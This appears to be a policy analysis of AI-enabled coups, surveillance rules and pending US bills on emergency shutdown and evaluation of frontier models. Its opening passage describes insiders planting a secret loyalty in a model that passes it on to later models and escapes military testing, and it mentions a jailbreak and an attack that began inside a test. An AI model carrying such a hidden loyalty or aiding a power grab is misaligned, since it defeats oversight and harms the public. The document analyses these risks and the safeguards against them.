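They describe three ways a group might get such control. A president could openly replace officials with AI that obeys him personally. An insider could secretly train a loyalty into one model, which might pass it on to later models it helped build. Or a few people could keep the best systems for hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves.

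The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 illustrates the first step. The plotters included the heads of the army, the police and the KGB, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A rough calculation shows why numbers matter. If each participant has an independent 1% chance of refusing or exposing the plot,

chance that nobody does = 0.99^n

where n is the number of participants. With 1,000 participants the chance is about 0.004%, and with 20 it is 82%. Real people watch each other, so their refusals tend to come together, and one refusal may not stop a coup. But a plot that needs 20 people is clearly easier to organize than one that needs 1,000.

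The claim that AI could replace soldiers and officials is still a prediction. Today's agents can attack computer networks, but people crew most weapons, and no public evidence suggests that agents could run a ministry. The claim is therefore a poor guide to what might happen next year. It is more useful as a reason to decide who controls military agents before the armed forces depend on them, because soldiers and officials can't refuse orders once AI has replaced them.

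Leaving AI with private companies doesn't remove the danger. Davidson and his colleagues include company executives among the possible plotters. An executive could plant a secret loyalty in a model that the armed forces later buy, and military testing might miss it. Government inspection helps guard against this, and companies that can refuse some orders help keep a president in check. A single centralized project would weaken both protections by putting developers and officials on the same side.

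The paper recommends training models to refuse to help with a coup. This conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, in which the court treated training a model to refuse certain tasks as a form of manipulation. The Pentagon could answer that a coup is not a "lawful use", so its contracts never required a model to assist one. But a model ordered to cut off a city's phones may be unable to distinguish a plotter from an officer responding to a terrorist attack. The paper also recommends outside audits for hidden loyalties and sharing powerful systems among more people, neither of which depends on a model's judgement during a crisis.

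### Surveillance and the June memorandum

Mass surveillance has also needed a lot of labour. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people, and used even more informants, to watch a population of 16 million. Agents could read messages and combine records at a tiny fraction of the cost, so legal limits on surveillance matter more as the need for labour stops being a practical limit.

EPIC mainly criticizes Memorandum 11 for replacing detailed protections with a general promise. Biden's framework barred agencies from some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny for others and set minimum practices for managing risk. The new memorandum requires agencies to use AI in ways "consistent with" constitutional rights, civil liberties and privacy law, but EPIC complains that it gives them little guidance on how to do this.

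The government's answer is partly right, because the Constitution binds agencies whatever a memorandum contains, and dropping the framework did not make any illegal search legal. But a general duty to obey the law doesn't help much where the law has gaps, as it does for purchased personal data. If an analyst wants an AI agent to search millions of purchased records, fewer written rules now limit that search.

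EPIC also objects to a reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because the law also protects many noncitizens, such as green-card holders. The phrase can't take away their rights, but officials might protect them less carefully because of it. The classified annex could contain stronger rules, but the people those rules protected would have no way to rely on them. Biden's protections were fragile for another reason, which is that they rested on presidential orders that his successor could withdraw with a signature.

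### The bills before Congress

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that states were acting because there was still no comprehensive federal law. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Larger developers would have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire independent evaluators.

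LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September, and he hoped to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). No vote appears to have followed.

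Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill. On 19 November she published a summary, but not the full text, of a version that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

| Proposal | Who could halt a model? | On what grounds? | Status in early December 2026 |
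|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | In committee, with a rewrite under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Certain serious incidents | In committee |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | A serious and immediate danger | Outline only |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | A near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Private draft |

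The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover the kind of accident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Homeland Security would have to consult the director of national intelligence before using its powers under the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). This would give the intelligence agencies a formal role in shutdowns.

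Three House members announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Their outline combines emergency powers with incident reporting and due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a separate plan to have NIST lead model testing. A more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal safety agency (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

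Most of these proposals restrain companies far more than they restrain the government's own use of AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a secret but lawful surveillance programme would not count, however many people it affected. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, warns that industry proposals for audits focus on catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

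### Would a statute have changed the June shutdown?

The nineteen-day shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a useful test of these proposals. Bullock argues that even if officials were right to worry about Fable 5, they acted hastily, on doubtful legal authority and without due process for Anthropic.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to state the basis for an order, what it restricted and what the developer must do to end it. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger were too imminent. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

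These would be large improvements. Anthropic might have fixed the jailbreak without taking either model offline, and it would at least have known what officials wanted. But the shutdown might have lasted just as long, because the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. That order could last up to 45 days, more than twice as long as the June controls.

The published criteria might also have helped Anthropic less than they appear to. An imminent catastrophic risk means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Officials could have argued that a jailbroken hacking model met this test. Anthropic's complaint that other companies' models had the same weaknesses might not have succeeded, because the bill's exception for information available elsewhere doesn't count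 other AI models as a source.

A bigger gap is that officials would have to use the bill's procedure only when they restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and they could choose different grounds. In June the Commerce Department relied on export law and the danger from foreign military intelligence services. It could do so again and avoid the new hearing. Congress could close this gap by requiring the same procedure for any order that in practice takes a model away from American users.

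Anthropic's draft would have changed more. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and that no other agency could suspend it. Lutnick would have needed evidence before the shutdown instead of after it. Anthropic benefits from such a rule, and a judge might take too long in an emergency. A short emergency order that expired within a few days unless a judge extended it would address much of the concern about delay.

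### Would the other checks have helped?

A civilian evaluation could have established whether the jailbreak was serious and whether it worked on competitors' models. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so its staff would have been checking a decision by their own boss. The evaluation would have been a much stronger check if CAISI had also been required to send its results to Congress.

Lutnick would have had less influence over independent evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would hire one, and that evaluator could examine the developer's internal records at any time. An evaluator that already knew Anthropic's safeguards could have quickly given Commerce a second opinion. It could also have led to an earlier shutdown, because it would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.

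Leicht thinks good outside evaluators would weaken the argument that only intelligence agencies have the necessary skill. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no independent private market for this work exists yet, and proposes that the government do it at first. Bullock warns that evaluators paid by the companies they inspect may compete to be the least troublesome. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by having Commerce license evaluators and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence from the industry. Evaluators that need a licence from Commerce may still hesitate to contradict its Secretary.

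Leicht mentions the National Transportation Safety Board as a model for an AI incident investigator. It investigates plane crashes and can issue subpoenas, but it doesn't regulate airlines. A similar body for AI would have arrived too late to shorten the shutdown, but it could have found out how serious the jailbreak was. If its subpoenas reached government offices as well as companies, it could also have examined whether officials singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Voluntary disclosure is not a good substitute. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, although uncertainty about the scope of the EU's reporting duty may partly explain this.

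Whistleblower protection for AI workers would probably have changed little, since officials reportedly learned of the jailbreak from another company. It would matter more if a developer and an agency were hiding a danger together. Bullock prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, which would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken the law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no section on whistleblowers. Officials who suspected that the June letter was an act of revenge would have needed protection too. Most civilian federal employees have some protection when they report an abuse of authority, but the NSA's staff have a separate, weaker system. Moving decisions from Commerce to the NSA would therefore make such reports riskier.

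The FRONTIER Act would require that Congress receive every emergency order. If this rule had applied to the shutdown, people who didn't work for Trump would have seen the reasons for it. Members of Congress could not have lifted the controls themselves, but they could have compared Lutnick's reasons with Anthropic's account and held a hearing while the models were still offline.

### What could become law?

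Leicht and Bullock disagree about how long Congress can wait. Leicht wants a modest law soon, because officials gain power while Congress deliberates. He also notes that laws passed in a crisis often give the executive more power, as the Patriot Act did after the September 11 attacks. Bullock opposed passing the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act because it would have overridden too many state laws. But he said that replacing only the state rules that the federal law duplicated would be a reasonable compromise, and the July version comes much closer to that.

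All unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. Based on Lau and colleagues' figures, Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks whistleblower protection, incident reporting to Congress and kill switches might attract majorities that large. Whistleblower protection and incident reporting would have done little to shorten the June shutdown, and a kill switch would give the executive another way to order a shutdown. A right to a prompt hearing would have helped Anthropic more, but Trump would have to sign a bill that limits his own officials. Congress could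 attach the hearing right to a spending or defence bill that he would find hard to veto.

Congressional committees can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists dozens of promised investigations, including one into surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security and its contractors. The new committees could also demand the June letter and the secret threshold for reviewing models. The administration could refuse, and a court fight over the documents might last until the models in question are no longer at the frontier.
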